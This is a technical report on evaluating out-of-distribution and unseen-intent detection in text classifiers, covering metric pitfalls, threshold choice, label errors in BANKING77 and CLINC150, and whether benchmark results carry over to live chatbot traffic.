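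The published percentages are enough to recover the counts. RoBERTa rejected 97.0% of the far queries, or 970. If these were 92.9% of all rejections, it made about 1,044 rejections, including 74 false alarms. It also rejected 78.4% of the 350 near queries, or about 274, and the same calculation gives 75 false alarms. So it wrongly rejected about 15% of supported queries in both tests.

| Unseen queries | Supported queries rejected | Unseen queries rejected | Published precision | Precision with 1,000 unseen | Precision with 350 unseen |
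|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 74 of 500 | 970 of 1,000 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 82.1% |
| Near | 75 of 500 | 274 of 350 | 78.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |

The gap in precision shrinks from 14 points to less than 2 if each test has 1,000 unseen queries, and to between 3 and 4 if each has 350. Most of the published gap therefore comes from the difference in test mixtures. The mixture does not affect the gap in recall (97.0% against 78.4%), which is the real evidence that near queries are harder. The recalculated precision gaps are approximate because the published percentages are averages over several training runs, and precision calculated from average counts need not equal the average precision.

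The same correction changes little on BANKING77, where precision was 68.7% on far queries and 46.3% on near ones, because the two sets of queries are almost the same size. The 27 withheld intents have 40 test queries each, which makes 1,080 near queries, and there are 1,000 far ones. The precision gap comes from false alarms. RoBERTa rejected about 21% of supported queries in the far test and about 52% in the near test, where it used a stricter threshold.

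### One class among many

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, and all texts from unseen classes count as one class. With five known newsgroups, that class counts for one sixth of the score, although three quarters of the test posts belong to it. With all 150 CLINC150 intents known, it counts for 1/151 of the score, although 18% of the queries are out of scope.

A system that classifies every known text correctly but never rejects anything can still get a high macro-F1 on CLINC150. If its 1,000 wrong answers were spread evenly, they would add six or seven false positives to each intent's 30 correct queries. Each intent would then have an F1 of 90%, and macro-F1 would be 89%. If all the wrong answers fell on ten intents, macro-F1 would be 95%. On the newsgroups, never rejecting anything would add 900 false positives to each group's 300 correct posts and leave a macro-F1 of 33%.

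Overall macro-F1 can hide poor detection of unseen classes. In the ADB experiments on StackOverflow with 75% of classes known, Zhang and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 75.1% for DOC, but an F1 of only 16.8% on unseen texts. The 15 known classes average 79.0%, and the unseen texts count as just one more class, so the overall figure is (15 × 79.0 + 16.8) / 16. ADB beats DOC by 57 points on unseen texts, but this adds fewer than 4 points to its macro-F1. The later comparison in *DROID* puts DOC at 65.3% on unseen texts in this setting, so the 16.8% may reflect the implementation more than the method.

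Papers also use two formulas for macro-F1. Fei and Liu compute F1 for each class and average the results. *DROID* defines it as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. If one class has 100% precision and 50% recall, and another has the reverse, the first formula gives 67% and the second 75%. The two formulas give the same score for the unseen class on its own.

### Who sets the threshold

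The best threshold also depends on the mixture. Suppose the detector from the first example can also run at a lenient threshold, where it rejects 70% of unseen texts and only 1% of known ones. The strict threshold has the higher F1 on unseen texts when half the texts are unseen (93% against 82%), but the lenient one has the higher F1 when 2% are unseen (64% against 28%). A researcher who tunes for F1 on a balanced validation set will choose the strict threshold, which would be a poor choice for a service that receives few unsupported requests.

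For their near and far queries, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sum of known-intent accuracy and unseen recall. This choice does not depend on the mixture, because both measures are rates, but it treats a point of accuracy as equal in value to a point of recall. If 2% of 1,000 requests are unseen, a point of known-intent accuracy is about ten requests and a point of recall is a fifth of a request. They also chose separate thresholds for the near and far tests, whereas a working assistant needs one threshold for everything its users send.

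Validation data that include examples of unseen classes give researchers information a developer may not have. Larson and colleagues used out-of-scope validation queries collected in the same way as the test queries. Gangal and colleagues went further on SNIPS. They chose the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on validation queries from the same intents they had held out, so their F1 scores are for a detector tuned to those particular intents. Their AUROC figures don't depend on a threshold, although tuning other settings could still affect them.

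Some methods need the share of unseen classes instead. Fei and Liu criticized three rival methods, W-SVM, PI-SVM and PI-OSVM, for this, but supplied the information so that they could run them. The two recommended ways to set the threshold used either the share of unseen classes in the test or an "openness" score based on the numbers of training and test classes. Fei and Liu tried both and chose the share of unseen classes because it gave better results.

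The paper's own method, cbsSVM, used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while W-SVM and PI-SVM had the advantage of extra information for setting theirs. This advantage mattered less than one might expect. With two of ten newsgroups known, the linear versions of W-SVM and PI-SVM both scored 66.6% and cbsSVM scored 41.7%, but the 1-vs-Set Machine scored 67.8% with default settings and without the extra information. In most other settings, cbsSVM outperformed all of these methods.

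A developer who has only texts from known classes can choose a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of them in validation. If later texts from those classes are similar, the false positive rate will stay near 5%, but this method does not control recall. One definition of FPR95 sets the threshold this way, accepting 95% of in-distribution (ID) texts. The other sets it to catch 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts, which requires the scores of the OOD test texts, so it can be used to compare detectors but not to choose a threshold in advance.

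One of the two procedures that *DROID* describes for setting the threshold is to maximise accuracy on known texts alone. This doesn't work because rejecting a known text is always an error, so no threshold can do better than zero, which rejects nothing. The paper's threshold of 0.7 makes sense only because the validation data also included unrelated texts. These were questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, which are probably easier to reject than an unsupported banking request.

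### Tuning on some held-out classes and testing on others

Nested splits let researchers tune a detector on unseen classes without using those in the test. With BANKING77, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Hold out 37 of the 77 intents and put them aside until the final test.
2. Divide the other 40 into 20 practice known intents and 20 practice unseen ones.
3. Train a classifier on the first 20 and try out detector settings on validation queries from all 40.
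4. Train a new classifier on all 40 and apply the chosen settings.
5. Test it on queries from all 77 intents.

Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) used such splits in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*. Their method, MixDiff, joins a query to other texts and compares the change in the classifier's uncertainty with the change for known examples of the predicted intent. They tuned it on practice splits with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known and kept the settings with the best average AUROC, because they assumed nobody would know the true ratio in advance.

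Nested splits require extra training runs, and the practice task differs slightly from the final one because the practice classifier above knows 20 intents and the final one knows 40. Talur and colleagues found that unseen queries move closer to the known ones as intents are added, so a distance threshold chosen on the practice task may accept too many unseen queries in the final test. This is less of a concern for Lee and colleagues' results because they tuned settings rather than a threshold.

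With enough classes, researchers can keep separate groups of unseen classes for different stages. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a general scheme with one set of known classes and three sets of unseen ones, for training, validation and testing. The unseen sets for training and validation can be empty if a method does not need them. The image benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) keeps its OOD validation images separate from its test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* also reports that in the previous version some classes used as OOD training data overlapped with the OOD test classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification of classes the model had already seen.

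### Luck in the choice of classes

Even with a clean procedure, scores can vary widely with the choice of held-out classes. Gangal and colleagues tested MSP on SNIPS with 75% of intents known. Across five random choices of intents, its FPR95 averaged 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.1 points. Since a rate can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean indicates that MSP did far worse than its average on at least one choice.

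The AUROC of a plain language model had a standard deviation of 5.9 points on SNIPS but 0.1 on ROSTD, where the unseen sentences stay the same in every run. This suggests that the choice of classes causes much of the variation on SNIPS, though the small test set of 700 queries probably adds some noise as well. SNIPS has so few intents that there is little reason to sample splits. If the rule for keeping 75% of the intents leaves one out, only seven splits exist, and a researcher can run them all.

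Kirchheim and colleagues used image datasets to measure how often chance determines which detection method ranks first. They ran five methods on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, then repeatedly drew five results per method and recorded which method had the best average, as if each draw were a published experiment. Temperature scaling, OpenMax and ODIN each had a substantial chance of coming first. When two methods were compared on one dataset, five splits or fewer were enough to establish a significant difference in AUROC in only six comparisons, and 1,000 were not enough in several others.

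These results are somewhat pessimistic for a researcher who runs every method on the same splits, because the significance test treats the two sets of scores as independent. If one method scores 80%, 85% and 90% on three splits and another scores 80.4%, 85.4% and 90.4%, the second wins by the same amount every time, even though the gap is far smaller than the spread within each set. Something similar may be true of MixDiff, which raised AUROC by only about 0.4 points on average, while scores on BANKING77 varied by 3 to 4 points between splits. But MixDiff improved all four of the detection scores it was combined with on all four intent datasets, which would be surprising if it had no effect.

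If a paper copies its competitors' averages from earlier work, readers cannot compare the methods split by split, so every difference in its table may be subject to the full variation between splits.

### Different rates under the same name

Gangal and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of rejected texts that are ID when the system catches 95% of OOD texts. This is one minus the precision, so it would change with the mixture of ID and OOD texts. But their results table lists an FPR95 of 100% for MSP on ROSTD, which is impossible under this definition because the rejected texts would include the OOD texts the system caught. The table probably reports the usual rate, the share of ID texts that are rejected.

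Erlygin and Zaytsev take their terms from face recognition, where a false positive means accepting a stranger. Their "false positive identification rate" of 10% means that the system accepts 10% of unseen texts, so its recall, as this report uses the term, is 90%. A reader used to counting unseen texts as positives would conclude that the system rejects 10% of known texts. Their false negative rate counts both known texts that the system rejects and those it assigns to the wrong known class, so it can't be converted into a false positive rate for rejection without more information.

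### What a comparable report has to state

Counts are more useful than a single percentage. A paper should report how many known and unseen texts were in the test and how many of each the system rejected. It should also report how many known texts the system accepted but put in the wrong class. Readers can then compute precision and F1 on unseen texts for whatever mixture they expect. Papers should give separate counts for held-out intents and added out-of-scope queries, and for queries near to and far from the known classes. To recompute macro-F1, readers need the counts for each class.

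The paper also has to explain how the researchers chose the threshold and other settings, which data they used to do so, and whether those data included any of the test's unseen classes. It should report AUROC alongside the results at that threshold, so that readers can tell a poor detection score from a good one with a badly placed threshold. It should also state the positive class and the formula for each measure, which takes one sentence.

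Finally, papers should list the held-out classes alongside the results for each split. Five rows for SNIPS, one per split, each with its held-out intents, would have shown which intents MSP failed to detect.

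## Whether benchmark results carry over to real unseen inputs

Suppose a detector rejects 90% of the queries from held-out banking intents in a published test. A bank that then expects it to catch 90% of its customers' new kinds of request is relying on four assumptions:

1. The held-out intents resemble the ones that customers will bring up later.
2. The benchmark's labels are right.
3. When the detector rejects a query, it does so because the query's class is new.
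4. A detector that beats its rivals on the benchmark will also beat them on the bank's own traffic.

### Do held-out classes resemble future ones?

One team published all 77 intents of BANKING77 for one kind of business, with one idea of how narrow an intent should be. An intent removed from that list to serve as an unseen class therefore matches the remaining ones in breadth and style. Some methods rely on this similarity. In *WOT-Class*, which describes a system for finding new classes in text, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) expect unknown classes to be of the same general kind as the known ones and equally detailed. They argue that someone who sees the classes "Awesome" and "Good" would expect "Terrible" and "Bad". That works for a rating scale, but customers don't know the bank's list, so their new requests may be broader than any existing intent, overlap with several of them, or concern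 an event that nobody foresaw.

The Covid-19 pandemic was such an event. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected queries sent to three working chatbots, one of them for a mattress retailer. Two customers asked how the shop could deliver during the lockdown or with Covid-19 around. Annotators marked both questions as out of scope, but all four commercial platforms in the study classified them as requests to check whether the shop delivered to a certain postcode. The training queries probably date from before the pandemic. If so, the platforms failed to detect questions that were new in both subject and vocabulary, though two examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

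New classes also tend to start small, whereas a random draw can hold out a class of any size. *WOT-Class* holds out the least frequent half of the classes to imitate emerging ones. This only matters if the classes differ in size. In one of its news collections, the largest class has 27 times as many texts as the smallest, but in three of its seven datasets, all classes are the same size.

Splitting the data by date would allow a more direct test. HuffPost published the headlines in its news collection between 2012 and 2022, so researchers could train a classifier on the early years and test it on topics that first appear later. Choosing the unseen classes at random ignores this order, so a classifier may train on articles from 2022 and then be tested on "unseen" ones from 2012. The *HINT3* queries cover only 15 days, which is too short to show how detection accuracy changes as new classes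 keep arriving.

The best argument for held-out classes is that they isolate semantic shift better than the alternatives. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa on seven HuffPost categories and compared eight detection scores. A nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 99.8% on IMDB film reviews, 92.9% on tweets and 80.1% on headlines from the ten held-out categories. Seven of the eight scores did worse on the held-out headlines than on the tweets or any of the three review collections. The held-out headlines come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector can't do well on them by recognising the source. Real new requests often contain new vocabulary, so a held-out test may even underestimate how many a detector would catch, though the lockdown questions are a reason not to rely on this.

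### Errors and overlaps in the labels

*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), the paper that introduced BANKING77, acknowledges that some of its intents partly overlap. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, searched the 10,003 training queries for errors in two ways:

- **Confident learning.** They trained a classifier on nine tenths of the queries, had it predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every query had a prediction. They then flagged queries whose given label looked implausible in light of the predictions. This found 965 queries, spread over 75 of the 77 intents.
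- **Similarity.** They flagged queries whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a query under a different label. This found 590 queries in 49 intents.

Together, the two methods flagged 1,428 queries, or 14%, but agreed on only 127 of them. For example, two nearly identical questions about how long a card will take to arrive have different labels, card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate.

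Nobody checked the flagged queries by hand for the study, so the 14% are only suspected errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller asked people to review labels that confident learning had flagged in ten other datasets, and 51% were wrong. At that rate, about 490 of the 965 would be real errors, or 5% of the training queries. The similarity method can also flag correct labels, because people use almost the same words to ask when a bill is due as to ask how much it is. Ying and Thomas's classifier improved from 88.2% to 92.4% accuracy when they removed the flagged queries. This is weak evidence, because a similar classifier had helped choose which queries to remove, and they removed them from the test data too.

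Overlapping intents such as card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate do the most harm when a random draw keeps one as known and holds out the other, because a sensible answer then counts as an error. Any given pair of intents in BANKING77 is split this way in 38% of draws when 25% or 75% of the intents are known, and in 51% when half are.

Wrong labels can also put examples of a held-out class into the training data. One training query labeled card_not_working asks about using the app to reset PIN attempts. A classifier trained on card_not_working is therefore trained on a PIN question, even if every PIN intent is held out. Ying and Thomas did not examine how common such errors are among the 3,080 test queries, on which published scores depend.

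Löwe and Silcock give examples of label errors in CLINC150 but no error rate. Five test queries about changing the name on a credit card account are labeled pin_change, and three about a lost school report card are labeled report_lost_card. These make up 17% and 10% of the test queries for the two intents, respectively. Their system sensibly placed all eight out of scope, but the benchmark counted them as false alarms.

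Label errors worsen some measures far more than others. Suppose that 60 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test queries really belonged to supported intents. A perfect detector would score them like any other supported query, and its AUROC would still be 97%. But to reject 95% of the queries labelled out of scope, it would have to reject the 940 correctly labelled ones and ten of the 60 mislabelled ones. At that threshold it would also reject about a sixth of all supported queries, so its FPR95 would be 17%.

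### Rejection because of a new class or a new style

Baran and colleagues' other experiments help to show what a rejection means. To test unseen classes, they trained RoBERTa on newsgroups about one subject (computing, politics or sport) and used the other two subjects as OOD. To test known classes in a new style, they trained it on one collection of reviews (IMDB, SST-2 or Yelp) and tested it on the other two, which have the same positive and negative classes. They also made nonsense headlines by randomly shuffling words among the headlines in each news category, keeping the number of words in each headline the same.

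The table gives the percentage of texts that four of the scores reject when set to accept 95% of ordinary known texts. The figures come from the paper's FPR95 results, which appear to treat in-distribution (ID) texts as the positive class. The ViM score combines a text's vector with its logits.

| Test texts | Unseen class? | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on another subject, average of six pairs | Yes | 55 | 75 | 78 | 90 |
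| Headlines from held-out categories | Yes | 18 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| Reviews from another source, average of six pairs | No | 23 | 22 | 54 | 59 |
| Nonsense made from known categories' words | No clear class | 9 | 11 | 14 | 11 |

ViM rejects 59% of reviews from another source, even though their classes were in its training data, but only 29% of headlines from categories that were not. Even MSP, which is less sensitive to style, rejects more of the reviews than of the held-out headlines. The rows come from classifiers trained on different data, so the table doesn't measure how often a single system would make each kind of rejection, but it shows that a rejection alone is poor evidence of a new class.

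Baran and colleagues count the rejected reviews as successes, and they recommend the nearest-neighbour score and ViM partly for that reason. A developer looking for new topics would count most of them as false alarms, since sentiment classifiers often remain accurate on reviews from another source. For that developer, the energy score looks better than the nearest-neighbour score because it rejects nearly as many posts on unseen subjects (75% against 78%) but less than half as many reviews (22% against 54%).

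The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the training texts. IMDB reviews average 231 words, Yelp reviews 133 and SST-2 sentences about ten. After training on IMDB, the nearest-neighbour score rejected 85% of Yelp reviews and 88% of SST-2 sentences. After training on SST-2, it rejected only 19% of Yelp reviews and 12% of IMDB reviews.

The scores made the opposite error on the nonsense headlines, accepting most of them. A person would reject nearly all of these headlines, but the four scores rejected only 9% to 14%, not much more than the 5% of real headlines they are set to reject. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier still behaves much like one that ignores word order. A new request that combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way is therefore likely to be accepted, as the questions about when a bill is due were. The same shuffling made headlines from held-out categories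 easier to detect, raising the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC from 80.1% to 88.7%, perhaps because a random sample of a category's words contains more of the typical ones than a real headline does.

### Do rankings hold on live traffic?

A benchmark can still help a bank choose between detectors if their ranking carries over to real inputs, even if their exact scores do not. There is some evidence that rankings are stable. Ranked by AUROC, Baran and colleagues' eight scores are in almost the same order on the held-out headlines and on all six newsgroup pairs, with only the top two switching. These tests all use the same network and involve new topics. The order is less stable when the style changes. The energy score does better than MSP on all six newsgroup pairs but slightly worse on all six review pairs. Live traffic contains changes in both topic and style, in unknown proportions.

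*HINT3* was one of the first public benchmarks to use messages from real users. Its test queries are the first messages that users sent to the chatbots of a mattress retailer (SOFMattress), a seller of fitness supplements (Curekart) and an online gaming company (Powerplay11). Experts wrote the training queries after studying past user queries. They wrote no out-of-scope training examples, because the possibilities are endless. The table shows each system's percentage accuracy on supported queries at a threshold of 0.1, which is low enough to accept most queries.

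| System | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.5 | 83.6 | 58.5 |
| Dialogflow | 73.1 | 75.0 | 59.6 |
| Haptik | 72.2 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| Rasa | 69.2 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| LUIS | 59.3 | 72.5 | 48.0 |

Systems of this type score above 90% on the supported queries of CLINC150. In this comparison, a different system leads on each dataset, although BERT leads on SOFMattress by only one query out of 231 and Rasa leads on Curekart by only two out of 452. On another dataset, Rasa trails Haptik by 17.5 points, a gap too large for a few queries to explain. Haptik is a product of the company where the researchers worked.

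The ranking changed again when Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed training queries that were close in meaning to others in their class. BERT and Dialogflow had been nearly tied on SOFMattress, but BERT's accuracy fell to 57.1% and Dialogflow's to 65.3%.

Those figures cover supported queries only. With out-of-scope queries included, the best overall accuracy on every dataset was in the low 70s. Since 708 of the 983 Powerplay11 queries are out of scope, a system that rejected every query would score 72% on that dataset. The researchers also report that most systems assigned high confidence to many out-of-scope SOFMattress queries. LUIS was the exception, but it misclassified more of the supported queries.

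Live queries can still have doubtful labels. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the *HINT3* queries, largely because the boundaries between intents were unclear. They marked a question about a 20% discount during lockdown as out of scope, although the chatbot has an intent for offers. They also had to mark any query in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope, whatever the user wanted. Part of the score for out-of-scope queries therefore measures how well a system recognises a change of language.

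Zaera and colleagues later compared systems on the same three datasets, and again none did best on all three. Their own fine-tuned system had the highest F1 on Curekart (79.1%), Claude 3 Haiku led on SOFMattress (81.5%), and the two-step method that checks a query against one intent's examples led on Powerplay11 (73.9%).

Results did not carry over reliably even from one set of live queries to another. On requests from their company's own assistant, Zaera and colleagues got worse results as they sent more queries to a Llama model that they had not fine-tuned. On the public *HINT3* datasets, sending the model every query instead of only the most doubtful ones raised the average F1 from 60.7% to 62.3%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on supported queries by nearly nine points on the company's data but lowered it on all three public datasets, including by six points on SOFMattress.

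Drawing training and test queries from different channels can have a similar effect. In one of the shopping datasets in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, the training queries come from a deployed assistant and the test queries come from a question-and-answer forum. Claude 3 Haiku rejected only 2 of the 56 out-of-scope queries in this dataset.

Neither *HINT3* nor Zaera and colleagues' study tests the same detectors on both held-out intents and live queries. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether detectors that do better on held-out intents also do better on live queries.

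### Benchmarks that are too easy or impossible

Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, argue that some benchmarks are trivial and others ask for the impossible, because the known classes determine which differences a classifier can notice. In the simplest version of their theory, each class i has a centre μ_i, and its examples scatter equally in every direction. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that combines differences between the centres:

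S = span(μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_{m−1} − μ_m)

Under some assumptions about training, a linear classifier's weights provably shrink to zero in directions outside S. So an unseen class that differs from a known class only in those directions gets the same outputs as the known class.

Suppose a bank's assistant supports two intents, with centres at (2, 0) for questions about the amount of a bill and (−2, 0) for transfers. The second number measures how strongly a request concerns a date. The centres differ only in the first number, so the classifier learns to ignore the second. It therefore can't distinguish questions about when a bill is due, centred at (2, 5), from questions about the amount. An unseen class centred at (0, 0) would stand out because it lies between the two known ones. The centres of m classes differ along at most m − 1 independent directions, which is another reason why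 a system that supports few intents may fail to detect new ones.

A second theorem extends the argument to non-linear classifiers but needs stricter conditions, such as independent inputs. Long and colleagues describe it as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of modern networks.

Experiments tested the idea on artificial points and on images. In the image experiments, one classifier learned 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another learned the same dogs as a single class alongside 99 other kinds of object. For detecting 26 new breeds with MSP, the AUROC was 74.0% with the first classifier and 51.4% with the second. None of the 15 detection methods exceeded 53.0% with the second classifier. A textual equivalent would be merging all bank card faults into one intent and then expecting the classifier to reject contactless faults.

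The boundary was less clear when the style of the images changed. A classifier trained to recognise objects should ignore drawing style, yet with MSP it detected quick sketches, an unfamiliar style, with an AUROC of 80.4%. For clip art, the AUROC was 53.0%. The classifier still identified 61.7% of objects in clip art but only 14.5% in the sketches, so the sketches had also changed the features it used to tell objects apart.

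Long and colleagues judge an existing benchmark by freezing a trained classifier and training a linear probe on its internal vectors to separate half of the OOD images from an equal number of ID images. The probe's AUROC measures how well a detector can separate the two groups after seeing examples of both. The table compares this score with the best ordinary detector's AUROC on four OOD sets, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID.

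| OOD images | Probe | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, photographs from nature | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| SSB-hard, classes close to the known ones | 96.8 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs of known classes | 98.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs of known classes | 66.5 | 58.9 |

Judged by the probe, iNaturalist is nearly solved and is of little use for comparing good methods. SSB-hard deserves more work, because the vectors contain a difference that current detectors miss. A low probe score, as on ImageNet-V2, suggests that a detector has little to find, which is the right result when the classes are the same. But the probe separates ImageNet-C almost perfectly, although those images also contain known classes. Like the word-based oracle that Arora, Huang and He trained on text, the probe detects any difference between two sets, even if their classes are the same.

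Long and colleagues did not test text, but they name it as future work. Researchers could easily run the probe on RoBERTa's vectors for BANKING77. A low score would suggest that training on the known intents gives a classifier no reason to distinguish the held-out ones. "Impossible" would apply only to that classifier, because a language model that reads the list of intents might separate a due date from an amount owed without any training on the difference.

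### Grouping and naming the rejected texts

Before a bank can support a new intent, somebody has to sort the rejected queries into groups, decide which groups matter and name them. Errors in rejection carry over into this work. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification*, which used images of handwritten characters, found the correct number of groups, ten, when it sorted only images from the unseen classes, but 14 when it sorted the images its classifier had rejected.

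Löwe and Silcock's system shows how much of the task language models can take over. It sorts a whole collection of texts, not only the rejected ones. Several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each read a sample and propose groups, each with a name and description. Another copy merges the proposals. More copies then test the groups on new texts, examine weak groups and revise the list before GPT-5-mini applies it to every text.

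On BANKING77, the first list had groups for forgotten, blocked and new PINs but none for changing a working one. The copy checking fresh queries could only place these requests in a neighbouring group, with low confidence. A search then found 40 of them, and the system added a group called "Change existing PIN". The final group contained 34 queries, all from BANKING77's change_pin intent, which has 40 queries in the collection.

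The system is less consistent about which queries belong to no group. In one run on CLINC150, it left 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries ungrouped. In another, it put 711 of them into groups, including new ones for general knowledge and household advice. Accuracy also depends heavily on the user's instructions. It fell from 93% to 69% on CLINC150 without a description of the kind of groups wanted. A bank might consider a group for household advice a useful discovery or irrelevant to its business, and it's impossible to tell which from the queries alone.

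A system can easily miss small classes. In a collection of question titles from 121 Stack Exchange websites, the system first proposed separate groups for three blockchain platforms, then merged them for lack of clear examples. Two of the platforms, EOSIO and Tezos, had only 19 and 15 titles, and fewer than half of those titles named their platform. In its first weeks, a new intent at a bank would likewise have only a handful of requests, few of which name the new product.
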